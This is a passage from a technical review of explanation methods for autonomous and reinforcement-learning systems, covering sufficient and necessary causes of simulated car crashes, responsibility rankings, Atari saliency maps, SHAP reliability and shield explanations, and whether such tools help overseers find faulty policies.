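Weaker guarantees don't always make the search easier either. Finding a minimum explanation is still NP-complete with a fixed baseline, and it is harder with probabilities, because even checking one set exactly involves counting. The greedy algorithm is also no longer justified, because adding a feature to an explanation can now make it fail. Suppose the braking vehicle drives on with an obstacle near, low speed and no signal, and the baseline is a clear road, high speed and no signal. The empty explanation passes, because the vehicle also drives on in the baseline.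 Adding the near obstacle makes the explanation fail, because the vehicle brakes when an obstacle is near and its speed is high.

### Guarantees over impossible inputs

A common objection to the full guarantee is that it covers inputs that can't occur, which makes explanations larger than necessary. Wu, Wu and Barrett call it unrealistic to allow every possible input, and give this as a reason for considering only small changes. The toy camera's explanation, for example, needs all three pixels partly because the guarantee covers images where an outer pixel is white while the middle one is bright, which never happens on a taxiway with a single painted line.

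The standard reply is to add a constraint. There is only one line, so the constraint here could be that at most one pixel is brighter than 0.5. If the middle pixel is 0.9, the others must be 0.5 or darker, so the middle pixel alone is sufficient. This explanation is as short as those from the weaker guarantees, but it holds for every image that satisfies the constraint. Counterexamples help find such constraints, because a person can look at the image the verifier returns and judge whether it could occur.

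The reply is convincing when someone can write the constraint down, as with the rules of Taxi or the movements of TurtleBot. This is much harder for real camera images. VeriX+ excludes brightness values outside the valid range, but nobody has a formula for what a taxiway looks like. Limiting the size of the changes is a poor substitute. It allows faint speckle that no camera would produce, which can make the explanation too long, and it excludes an ordinary shadow across the line, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

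LIME and SHAP can also mix feature values that never occur together. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that a network's response to such mixtures can mislead, and hope that training the network on them will make the response less misleading. Sufficient explanations depend more on choosing the right input domain, since a single unrealistic input can refute them.

Some of that sensitivity is useful for safety. A second line at a junction or a strip of snow beside the taxiway would break the one-line constraint, so the guarantee would no longer apply in the kind of situation that worries an overseer. If the constraint is simple enough, software on the aircraft could test each image against it and raise an alarm when an image fails.

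## Crashes of a simulated self-driving car

A proof about one camera image covers one decision, but a crash usually results from many decisions in a row. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains a crash in terms of the obstacles on the track. Each obstacle is a feature that is either present or absent.

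Most of their crashes come from LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network has to drive a car along a track without hitting anything. At every step, the network receives a lidar scan of the track ahead and sets the acceleration and steering. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each scan is an image of 100 by 50 pixels, and its figures imply about 64 scans per run. Fixing features at every step, as Bassan and colleagues did for GridWorld and TurtleBot, would therefore mean choosing among some 320,000 pixels. If each obstacle is a feature instead, a scene with 15 obstacles has only 15 features.

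This approach needs no verifier and no access to the network. The researchers remove some obstacles, run the simulation again and check whether the same crash happens. They need to run each reduced scene only once because they assume that a scene always plays out the same way. That isn't true of every simulator, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) presents methods for tests whose outcome varies from run to run.

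Two crashes count as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), who began this line of work, explain in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* that if any crash counted, the search might return obstacles that make the car crash somewhere else. If the whole path had to match, the slightest change would count as a different outcome, and no explanation could be found. They also leave out obstacles the car had not yet observed when it crashed, since these can't have affected it. The shape of the track stays fixed, so each explanation applies to one track.

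### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

An engineer may want to reproduce a crash, for example to collect similar scenes for testing, or may want to find a small change to the scene that would have prevented it. Yaacov and colleagues define one type of cause for each aim. Let $D$ be the set of obstacles in the crash scene, and let $r(S)$ be the outcome when only the obstacles in $S$ are on the track.

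- A sufficient cause is a minimal set $S$ with $r(S) = r(D)$. These obstacles bring about the same crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A necessary cause is a minimal set $N$ with $r(D \setminus N) \neq r(D)$. Removing these obstacles from the full scene changes the outcome.

In the main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient cause, because the car crashes in the same way when only these three are on the track. But removing obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place, which makes {1, 5, 6} a sufficient cause too. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent the crash, so {1, 3} is a necessary cause, although these two obstacles don't reproduce the crash by themselves.

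Yaacov and colleagues add that removing a whole sufficient cause may not prevent a failure either, since another one may remain. For example, the braking vehicle still brakes because of the obstacle and the speed after the signal turns off. The scene with obstacle 6 is different because both of its sufficient causes contain the obstacle that the car hits, so removing either cause also removes that obstacle and prevents that particular crash. The distinction matters in practice when nobody can move the obstacle.

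The word "necessary" is also stronger than the definition justifies. The outcome counts as changed even if the car hits a different obstacle, so removing a necessary cause may not prevent a crash. The earlier paper by Elimelech and colleagues shows a run in which one crash replaces another.

### What one run on an empty track proves

Yaacov and colleagues call both types of cause "explanations", but their sufficient cause is a much weaker claim than a sufficient explanation of a policy's action. It covers only a track with no other obstacles, while a sufficient explanation would cover every arrangement of them. The otherwise empty track is a fixed baseline, like the black pixels for the toy camera.

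Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that they test against a single neutral scene and that a more general definition would use a set of scenes. The introduction to the later paper is less precise. It describes a sufficient cause as enough for a failure "even if all other elements are changed or removed", but the definition covers only the case where all of them are removed at once.

One scene in Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, has only one sufficient cause, {7, 8, 9}.

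| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| all | yes |
| 7, 8 and 9 only | yes |
| all except 0 | no |
| all except 5 | no |

In the last two rows, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are still in place, but the crash doesn't happen. Presumably the remaining obstacles send the car along a different path. An engineer who kept these three obstacles and varied the rest could therefore get many scenes without the crash.

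A necessary cause is closer to its counterpart for features, the contrastive explanation. If the only features are whether each obstacle is present, the two are the same, because every obstacle is present in the crash scene and the only possible change is to remove some. A single run confirms that removing them prevents the crash. If obstacles can also move, a contrastive explanation may be smaller, since shifting one obstacle slightly might prevent a crash that removing it would not.

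Yaacov and colleagues write that neither type of cause can be deduced from the other. This is true under their definitions, but the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations still holds for the stricter kind of sufficiency. Keeping a set of obstacles guarantees the crash, whichever others we remove, exactly when the set includes at least one obstacle from every necessary cause. In the scene above, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so a set with the stricter guarantee must contain all five, not just the three in the sufficient cause. A tool could compute such sets from a complete list of necessary causes, but finding them all would take many runs. The guarantee still wouldn't cover moving or adding obstacles.

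Like other fixed baselines, removing obstacles one at a time does not reliably find a minimal sufficient cause. Delta debugging, an established technique for shrinking failed software tests, stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. Removing two elements together might still leave a smaller set that causes the failure. To rule this out, the methods in these papers check every subset of the set they find.

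### Ranking obstacles by responsibility

With 18 removable obstacles, there are 262,144 sets to consider, so Yaacov and colleagues first rank the obstacles by degree of responsibility, a measure Chockler and Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and Blame* in 2004. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing any one of their votes would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

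For a crash, an obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary cause that contains it, or 0 if no necessary cause does. In the first scene, obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/2 each. Exact values take too many runs, so the algorithm estimates them:

1. Run the crash scene and list the movable obstacles that the car observes.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles, run the simulation for each group, and keep the groups whose removal changes the outcome.
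3. Discard any group that contains a smaller successful group.
4. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
5. Remove obstacles from the scene in order of their scores, running the simulation after each removal, until the outcome changes.
6. Search the subsets of the removed obstacles for the smallest one that still changes the outcome.

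If removing every movable obstacle changes the outcome, the algorithm always finds a necessary cause, because it confirms the result by simulation. This holds however poor the estimates are, since a bad ranking only adds simulation runs. The result is minimal, but a smaller necessary cause may exist among obstacles that the algorithm never removed.

Ranking features by responsibility resembles feature attribution and loses information in a similar way. Both of the braking vehicle's contrastive explanations contain two features, so all three features have a responsibility of 1/2, although SHAP gives the signal the highest score. Under the second policy, which never brakes without the signal, the signal's responsibility rises to 1 and the other two stay at 1/2. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two policies, which the Shapley values computed from sufficiency did not.

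*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a responsibility index from sufficient explanations. A feature's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient explanation that contains it. For the first braking policy, the signal scores 1 and each of the others scores 1/2. Both versions give zero to exactly the irrelevant features, but a reader has to know which version a tool uses.

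Responsibility scores can also differ greatly from SHAP scores on real data. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compares SHAP with a related responsibility score on credit data. The average overlap between their explanations was 0.263, where 0 means the two sets share nothing and 1 means they are identical.

Ties in responsibility are a practical problem for the search. In the scene with the sufficient cause {7, 8, 9}, obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 all correctly have a responsibility of 1, because removing any one of them avoids the crash, but these scores don't help to find the three that reproduce it. In the paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues therefore let obstacles move and score each one by $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change that involves that obstacle and alters the outcome.

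| Obstacle | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance-weighted responsibility | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The three obstacles in the sufficient cause now rank highest. A score of 0.90 means a change of size 0.11 was enough, whereas obstacle 0's score of 0.36 corresponds to a change of about 1.8. The new ranking also reduced the runs needed to find sufficient causes in scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles.

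### How many runs the search takes

The earlier study by Elimelech and colleagues covers 32 LiteRacer crashes. Sufficient causes had a median size of two obstacles in scenes with 6 obstacles and three in scenes with 15. In the 15-obstacle scenes, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs, while the guided search took 399, including 200 to estimate responsibility for ranking the obstacles. In the 6-obstacle scenes, exhaustive search took 64 runs and the guided search took 237, so ranking saves runs only when there are many obstacles.

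For necessary causes, Yaacov and colleagues used LiteRacer and a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, with each simulator's standard neural controller. They created 100 crashes on each of 15 track designs, 1,500 in total, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They kept the obstacle that the car hits in place, to exclude the trivial answer. The guided search used 50 runs to estimate responsibility. These are some of the average numbers of runs:

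| Track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, short and wide | 18 | 300 | 66 |
| LiteRacer, sine wave, short and narrow | 15 | 442 | 161 |
| LiteRacer, sine wave, short and narrow | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 18 | 2,047 | 1,607 |

The guided search needed fewer runs than exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, with reductions from 5% to 78%. Exhaustive search does fairly well because it tests the smallest sets first. With 18 movable obstacles, there are only 171 sets of one or two, so the search finishes quickly if a small necessary cause exists. On short, narrow tracks, both methods often needed more than a thousand runs.

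### Using necessary causes to find a safe variant

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary causes help find a counterfactual, a similar scene without the original crash. Their method spends a third of its runs looking for necessary causes. It then repeatedly picks one of them and moves its obstacles at random, leaving the other obstacles in place. They compared this method with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, a method from Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*.

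DeCaF trains a model on passing and failing tests, uses it to search for a passing input near a failing one, and checks the result in the simulator. Ghazal and colleagues built it for engineering models with input signals. In one example, an engine exceeds its speed limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF prevents this by changing two throttle values and one brake value.

In LiteRacer, with 400 runs per crash, random search and the method based on necessary causes both succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. These are the success rates with 100 runs per crash, averaged over the five obstacle counts:

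| MetaDrive track | Necessary causes | Random search | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve | 87% | 74% | 59% |
| straight | 74% | 38% | 27% |
| mixed | 80% | 60% | 54% |

Random search did better than DeCaF on all three tracks, so it is the harder baseline to beat. Necessary causes still did clearly better than random search, especially on the straight track. However, Yaacov and colleagues count a scene as a success if it avoids the original failure. The success rates may therefore include scenes in which the car hits something else, and an engineer who wants a safe run would have to exclude those.

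The scenes found through necessary causes were also closer to the original. With 400 runs, their average distance from it was the smallest in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. On the long, narrow sine-wave track with 19 obstacles, the average was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random search. These averages include only crashes for which all three methods succeeded. Some of the advantage over random search is built into the method, because it moves only a few obstacles and so keeps the scene similar.

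The extra accuracy took little extra time. On the same track, 400 runs took 15 minutes with necessary causes, 14 with random search and 22 with DeCaF. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that a repair could begin while the system is still operating. That might suit a robot that is stuck and waiting for help, but minutes of simulation would take too long for a car about to crash.

### What an overseer can do with the result

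Unlike an explanation of a single action, this analysis starts from an outcome already judged to be bad. The car hit an obstacle, so an overseer doesn't have to decide whether braking or turning was right. The overseer can also replay the scene and check whether there was room to pass, which is much easier with three obstacles than with fifteen. If there wasn't room, no controller could have avoided the crash, but the definitions of the two causes don't distinguish that case from a fault in the controller.

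Someone has to find a crash before it can be explained, so a fault that testing never triggers goes unexplained. Searching for failures is a separate task called falsification, and it can take much longer than explaining one. In the 2024 study by Elimelech and colleagues, with three obstacles per scene, random sampling tested an average of 182 scenes before finding a crash, and the best search method tested 89. A verified sufficient explanation covers untested inputs within its domain, whereas a sufficient or necessary cause is a fact about particular runs.

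An engineer could use a sufficient cause to find related crashes by keeping its obstacles, varying the others and running each new scene. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which uses known failures of driving software to generate more, shows that the runs are essential because a new scene may produce no failure or a different one. The papers on obstacle causes measure how fast the search is and how good the counterfactuals are, but not how often these new scenes crash again. That rate would be easy to measure and would show how useful sufficient causes are for reproducing crashes.

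These experiments avoid crashes by changing the scene, not the car. That could work in a warehouse, where someone can move a shelf. On a public road, the controller has to change, and knowing that obstacles 1 and 3 matter doesn't identify what is wrong with it. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) divides debugging into locating, explaining and repairing a fault. It also cites earlier research in which tools that ranked suspicious code did not always make repairs faster, so a list of obstacles may not save engineers time either.

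The small scene is a convenient test after a repair. If the car still crashes among the same three obstacles, the repair has failed. If it gets through, the network may have learned to handle only that arrangement, so the engineer also needs to test the original scene and new variants.

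## Tests of whether explanations expose a faulty policy

The search for obstacles that cause a crash starts from a failure that someone has already found. An overseer would rather find the fault before it causes a failure. An explanation helps with that only if three things happen. Someone has to explain a decision that the fault affects. The explanation has to differ from the one a sound policy would produce. The reader has to notice the difference and see that it matters, as most people would on finding the weather in the explanation of Yvette's trip. If each of these happens half the time, the overseer catches one fault in eight.

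Most of the experiments cover only part of this chain, and most concern feature attribution.

### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over an image, with bright areas where changing the pixels most affects the network's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain agents that play Atari video games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

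They then tested three claims of their own in versions of the games that let a researcher move any object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and the map lights up around the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. But the bright area faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

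In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies near the player seemed brighter, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. When the researchers moved enemies closer to the player or further away, the brightness hardly changed. Its correlation with distance was between −0.07 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

The Amidar maps also often marked the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The score doesn't help the agent choose a direction, so it is the kind of unexpected feature an overseer should look for. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes lowered the agent's reward to varying degrees, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness on the maps over time stayed much the same. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot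 confirm them.

The Amidar score is a more encouraging case for an overseer than that conclusion implies. The map highlighted a feature that should not matter, and the experiment confirmed that the agent depended on it. But the map could not show how much harm the dependence would do.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

A feature can also look normal in an explanation when it may be a sign of a faulty policy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by lining up its paddle with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

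Importance maps for deep networks trained on Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible because a good player would watch all three. Researchers found the fault using a different type of agent, which lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. In the state they inspected, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

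To check, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the tree agents and the deep networks dropped to the level of random play. An image with a missing paddle is unlike anything the networks saw in training, so the drop alone doesn't prove that they ignored the ball. In a fairer test, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues count the results of this test as evidence against the importance maps too. A tree agent trained without the opponent in its inputs could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

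The path through the decision tree is a sufficient explanation, though perhaps not a minimal one. Here it exposed a fault nobody had known about, but the researchers who noticed it had built the tool themselves. The path also explained only the tree agent, and it took a separate experiment to show that the deep networks had a similar fault.

SHAP might or might not have revealed the shortcut. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are each either high or low, each height is equally common, and the two always agree during play. The policy moves up exactly when the opponent's paddle is high, which it is now. The scores then depend on how SHAP fills in unknown features:

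| Unknown features filled in with | Score of opponent's paddle | Score of ball |
|---|---|---|
| values that occur together with the known ones in play | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| values drawn independently | 1/2 | 0 |

The first method, which Beechey and colleagues prefer, gives the ball half the credit even though the policy never uses the ball, so only the second method exposes the fault in the policy.

Sufficient explanations have the same weakness if the domain is too narrow. The opponent's paddle is the only minimal explanation when the domain includes all combinations of heights. If the domain includes only the combinations that occur in normal play, the ball alone is also sufficient, and the greedy algorithm may return only the ball. Restricting the domain to realistic states usually makes explanations shorter and more sensible, but here it would hide the shortcut. An overseer looking for shortcuts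 should use a domain in which features that normally vary together can vary independently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which has been checked by computer in the formal language Lean, assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, one Pong agent might follow the ball and another the opponent's paddle, with equal success. A ranking that stays the same for both agents is wrong about one of them. To avoid this error, the ranking must either change between agents, which gives up stability, or leave the two features unranked, which gives up completeness. Someone overseeing a single finished agent can give up stability, because they only need to know which feature that agent follows.

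### Cues that nobody is looking for

Shortcuts are easier to study in image classifiers, where researchers can plant them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. A model counted as faulty if the same alteration made it assign more than 85% of other images to that class. It counted as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every class and alteration.

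They then compared explanations of faulty and sound models using four attribution methods based on the network's gradients, so the results don't directly cover SHAP or LIME. When the tester knew which cue to look for, these methods detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the tester had only unaltered images, the explanations of faulty and sound models were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. The methods also raised false alarms, indicating that sound models relied on a cue they did not use.

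Unaltered images are a hard test because they contain no tag to highlight. In theory, a sufficient explanation could still expose the classifier's reliance on the tag. If adding a tag to the corner of an X-ray would change the classification, and the domain includes the tagged image, the explanation has to fix at least one pixel in that corner. An overseer might then wonder why an empty corner matters. SHAP could also give the corner a score if some of the images it uses to fill in missing pixels have tags. In practice, the guarantees for image classifiers usually cover only changes in brightness that are too small to produce a tag. Adebayo and colleagues did not test sufficient explanations.

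Their study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map, a ranking of the most influential training images, or a measure of how much the prediction depended on a named concept such as stripes. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible cues.

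None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the fault. In the informed group, only the concept measure helped, and only for visible cues. This measure requires the user to name the concept in advance, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to finding an unknown fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more encouraging, and its subtitle states that some of these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It introduces a score for comparing all types of explanation method. The score can show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but a person still has to recognise it, usually without a fault-free copy of the model for comparison.

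### A theorem about what scores can reveal

The failures so far might be due to particular methods or networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that part of the problem is more general. Let $x$ be the present input and $x_j$ one of its features. Choose any score $\phi$, and any function $g$ describing how the output should respond to that feature nearby. There is then a model $f$ for which every complete and linear attribution method gives feature $j$ the score $\phi$, while for all inputs $x'$

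$$|x'_j - x_j| \le \delta_j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = g(x'_j)$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the size of the change the user cares about. The score alone therefore gives no information about how the model responds to changes of that size.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, such as the average output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP meets both conditions. LIME is not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The class of possible models must also include one that behaves as $g$ requires near $x$ and differently elsewhere, and the method must use some inputs outside the range $\delta_j$, because otherwise the model's behaviour elsewhere could not affect the score.

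Suppose a policy sets a car's braking force from a single feature, the distance to the car ahead, and all distances from 0 to 10 metres are equally likely. The distance is now 5 metres and the force is 0.5. Under a sensible policy, the force rises steadily from 0.4 at 6 metres to 0.6 at 4 metres and is constant outside that range. A dangerous policy does the reverse, with the force falling from 0.6 at 6 metres to 0.4 at 4 metres. With one feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. The average is 0.5 for both policies, so the distance scores 0 under both. If both policies braked 0.3 harder at all distances above 8 metres, both scores would fall to −0.06, even though neither policy would have changed near 5 metres.

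An overseer who wants to know whether the car brakes harder as the gap closes can run the policy at 4 metres. A sufficient explanation over changes of up to one metre, with a small enough tolerance, would include the distance for both policies, which shows that the distance matters but not in which direction. The verifier's counterexample would show the direction, since it gives a nearby distance at which the force is different.

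The paper concludes that a test based only on such scores cannot do better than random guessing at telling two such models apart. This worst-case result doesn't show how often trained policies behave like the constructed ones. It also doesn't apply to someone who combines the scores with other evidence, as Atrey and colleagues did when they changed the game.

### Low scores and robots that fall

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested whether an overseer can safely ignore features with low SHAP scores. They used a simulated moon lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots. They averaged each feature's absolute SHAP scores over 1,000 states and all parts of the action, such as the forces on different joints. They then hid one feature at a time from the trained agent by replacing it with its average value, and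 ran the agent for 100 episodes.

If the scores reflect what matters for performance, hiding a high-scoring feature should lower the return (total reward) more than hiding a low-scoring one. The correlation between a feature's score and the return with that feature hidden should then be close to −1.

| Task | Features | Correlation between score and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.83 |
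| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The scores were a good guide for Swimmer, which cannot fall over, but useless for Hopper, a one-legged robot that can. Hiding almost any of Hopper's features ruined its performance. The drop was partly due to the particular agent, because new agents trained without one of the features from the start usually reached a return of about 3,000, compared with 3,660 for the original agent with all its features.

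Some features in the other tasks also had low scores but large effects on the return. In recordings of these cases, the robots fell over or reached a state that ended the episode early. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP may not handle interactions between features well. Averaging scores over states could also contribute to the mismatch. Suppose one sensor changes the action by 1 unit in the 1% of states just before a fall and has no effect in the rest, while a second sensor changes the action by 0.1 units in every state. The second sensor's average score would be ten times as high, although only the first prevents a fall.

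Features with low scores can also matter together. Engelhardt and colleagues report that hiding several features that had little effect individually often led to a complete breakdown. A ranking of individual features can't reveal this, but a sufficient explanation can, because it has to keep at least one feature from every group whose joint change could alter the action. However, it covers only one state and doesn't distinguish a harmless change of action from one that ends in a fall. Beechey and colleagues' outcome scores are closer to what an overseer needs here, because they directly measure the effect on the return. Engelhardt and colleagues leave such scores to future work.

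None of these agents had a known fault. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP and LIME to agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks, one of which did go wrong during training. It used both methods to explain the action of probing for a Linux machine at two points in training. After 10 episodes, the scores were small and spread over many features. After 25, they were concentrated on a feature that records successful probes.

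Goel and colleagues rate both methods "low" for diagnosis because a snapshot can't show when learning enters a new phase or becomes unstable. They rate their own method, which tracks internal signals throughout training, "high". These ratings are their own judgement, and they have not tested any of the methods with practitioners. The low ratings also seem a little harsh, since the scores clearly changed between the two snapshots, and more frequent snapshots might have shown when the change happened.

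The faulty agent was attacking a network of 500 machines. Between episodes 19 and 25, its policy became almost certain about each choice and stopped exploring. Its reward then collapsed, and from episode 28 until training ended it favoured a single action, connecting to a Git service. The researchers detected the problem from the policy's action probabilities, without explaining any decision. Feature explanations would also show the problem clearly in the extreme case where a policy takes the same action in every state, because every SHAP score for that action would be 0 and the empty set would be a sufficient explanation.

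### Choosing the safer of two agents

Other researchers have built explanations specifically around safety. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, train two networks to estimate what will follow from each action. One estimates the future reward, and the other estimates the future cost of safety violations:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_k \;\Big|\; s, a\Big]$$

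Here $c_k$ is the cost $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives less weight to later costs. The method then groups similar states and draws a graph whose arrows show the actions that lead from one group to another. The graph also shows each group's estimated risk and reward. Unlike ordinary attribution methods, it directs the overseer to risky states.

The user study had 270 participants. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle while an attacker sometimes replaced its actions. Participants compared an unprotected agent with one that had a safety patch, and chose the safer one. There were three patches and three types of explanation, with 30 people for each combination. These are the shares that chose correctly:

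| Safety patch | Risk and reward estimates only | Graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| **All three** | 70% | 84% | 81% |

The graph seems to have helped more than the estimates, and adding the estimates to the graph made no clear difference. The study can't show how much any of the explanations helped, because every group had one. Guessing would give 50%, but participants might have done better than that without an explanation, because they had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the patched agent succeeded. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the graphs worked well because they showed whether the agent reached its goal, but people who see an agent crash can tell that it is unsafe without understanding why.

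Participants also answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For unprotected agents, they got 48% right with the estimates, 60% with the graph and 60% with both. For patched agents, the figures were 69%, 74% and 77%. The explanations were therefore less helpful for the unsafe agents, which an overseer most needs to understand.

This method doesn't prove that its explanations are correct. The graph correctly predicted 63% of the original agent's actions, 43% of that agent's actions under attack, and about a third of the patched agents' actions. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63%, although the paper's introduction puts it below 33.5%. A clear explanation of something the agent doesn't do could mislead an overseer.

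### A proof about the world model

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do provide a proof, but of a different object. They explain a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. The shield relies on a world model, which lists the possible states and the probability of each transition between them. A model checker, a program that analyses every state of such a model, then computes the risk of each action:

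$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The term $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a safety violation that any policy could achieve over the remaining $h-1$ steps. The shield allows an action if the action's risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. A state is safe if the shield allows every action and critical if it allows only some. A state is dangerous if every action's risk exceeds the threshold, and unsafe if a violation has already happened.

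Small decision trees then explain the shield. In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is under 5 metres. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third tree shows that the car would reach position 5, and even braking from there would end in a collision.

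The first two trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, so the conditions along each path are a sufficient explanation of what the shield does. This guarantee covers every state in the world model, but not real situations that the model gets wrong. It also does not explain why the neural network prefers an action.

The strength of the safety guarantee also depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the agent starts in a state without risk, the shielded agent never violates the safety property in the model. The experiments on a slippery frozen lake used a threshold of 0.075. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may take another risk at the next step. Taking ten separate risks of 7% gives a 52% chance of at least one accident.

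Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable the trees are only by their size. For a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield is a table of 232,216 entries. One tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes, while the tree for risk categories has 57 and the trees for actions have 45 on average. For a taxiing aircraft, the table has 1,105 entries. The tree for the whole shield has 39 nodes, the tree for risk categories has 21, and the trees for actions have 6 on average. Smaller trees are probably easier to read, but the researchers leave a user study to future work.

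### Testing a policy with its own rules

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, replace the person who has to notice the fault with a measurement of reward. Their method, LEGIBLE, has four steps:

1. Record the policy's decisions and extract simple rules, using LIME scores to favour important features. One Pac-Man rule is to avoid going north if there is a wall to the north.
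2. Generalise each rule with symmetries supplied by a person. If the rule holds for north, it should hold for the other directions too.
3. Run the policy again while forcing it to obey the new rules.
4. If the reward rises significantly, report a weakness, because the policy had not learned to apply its own rule in similar situations.

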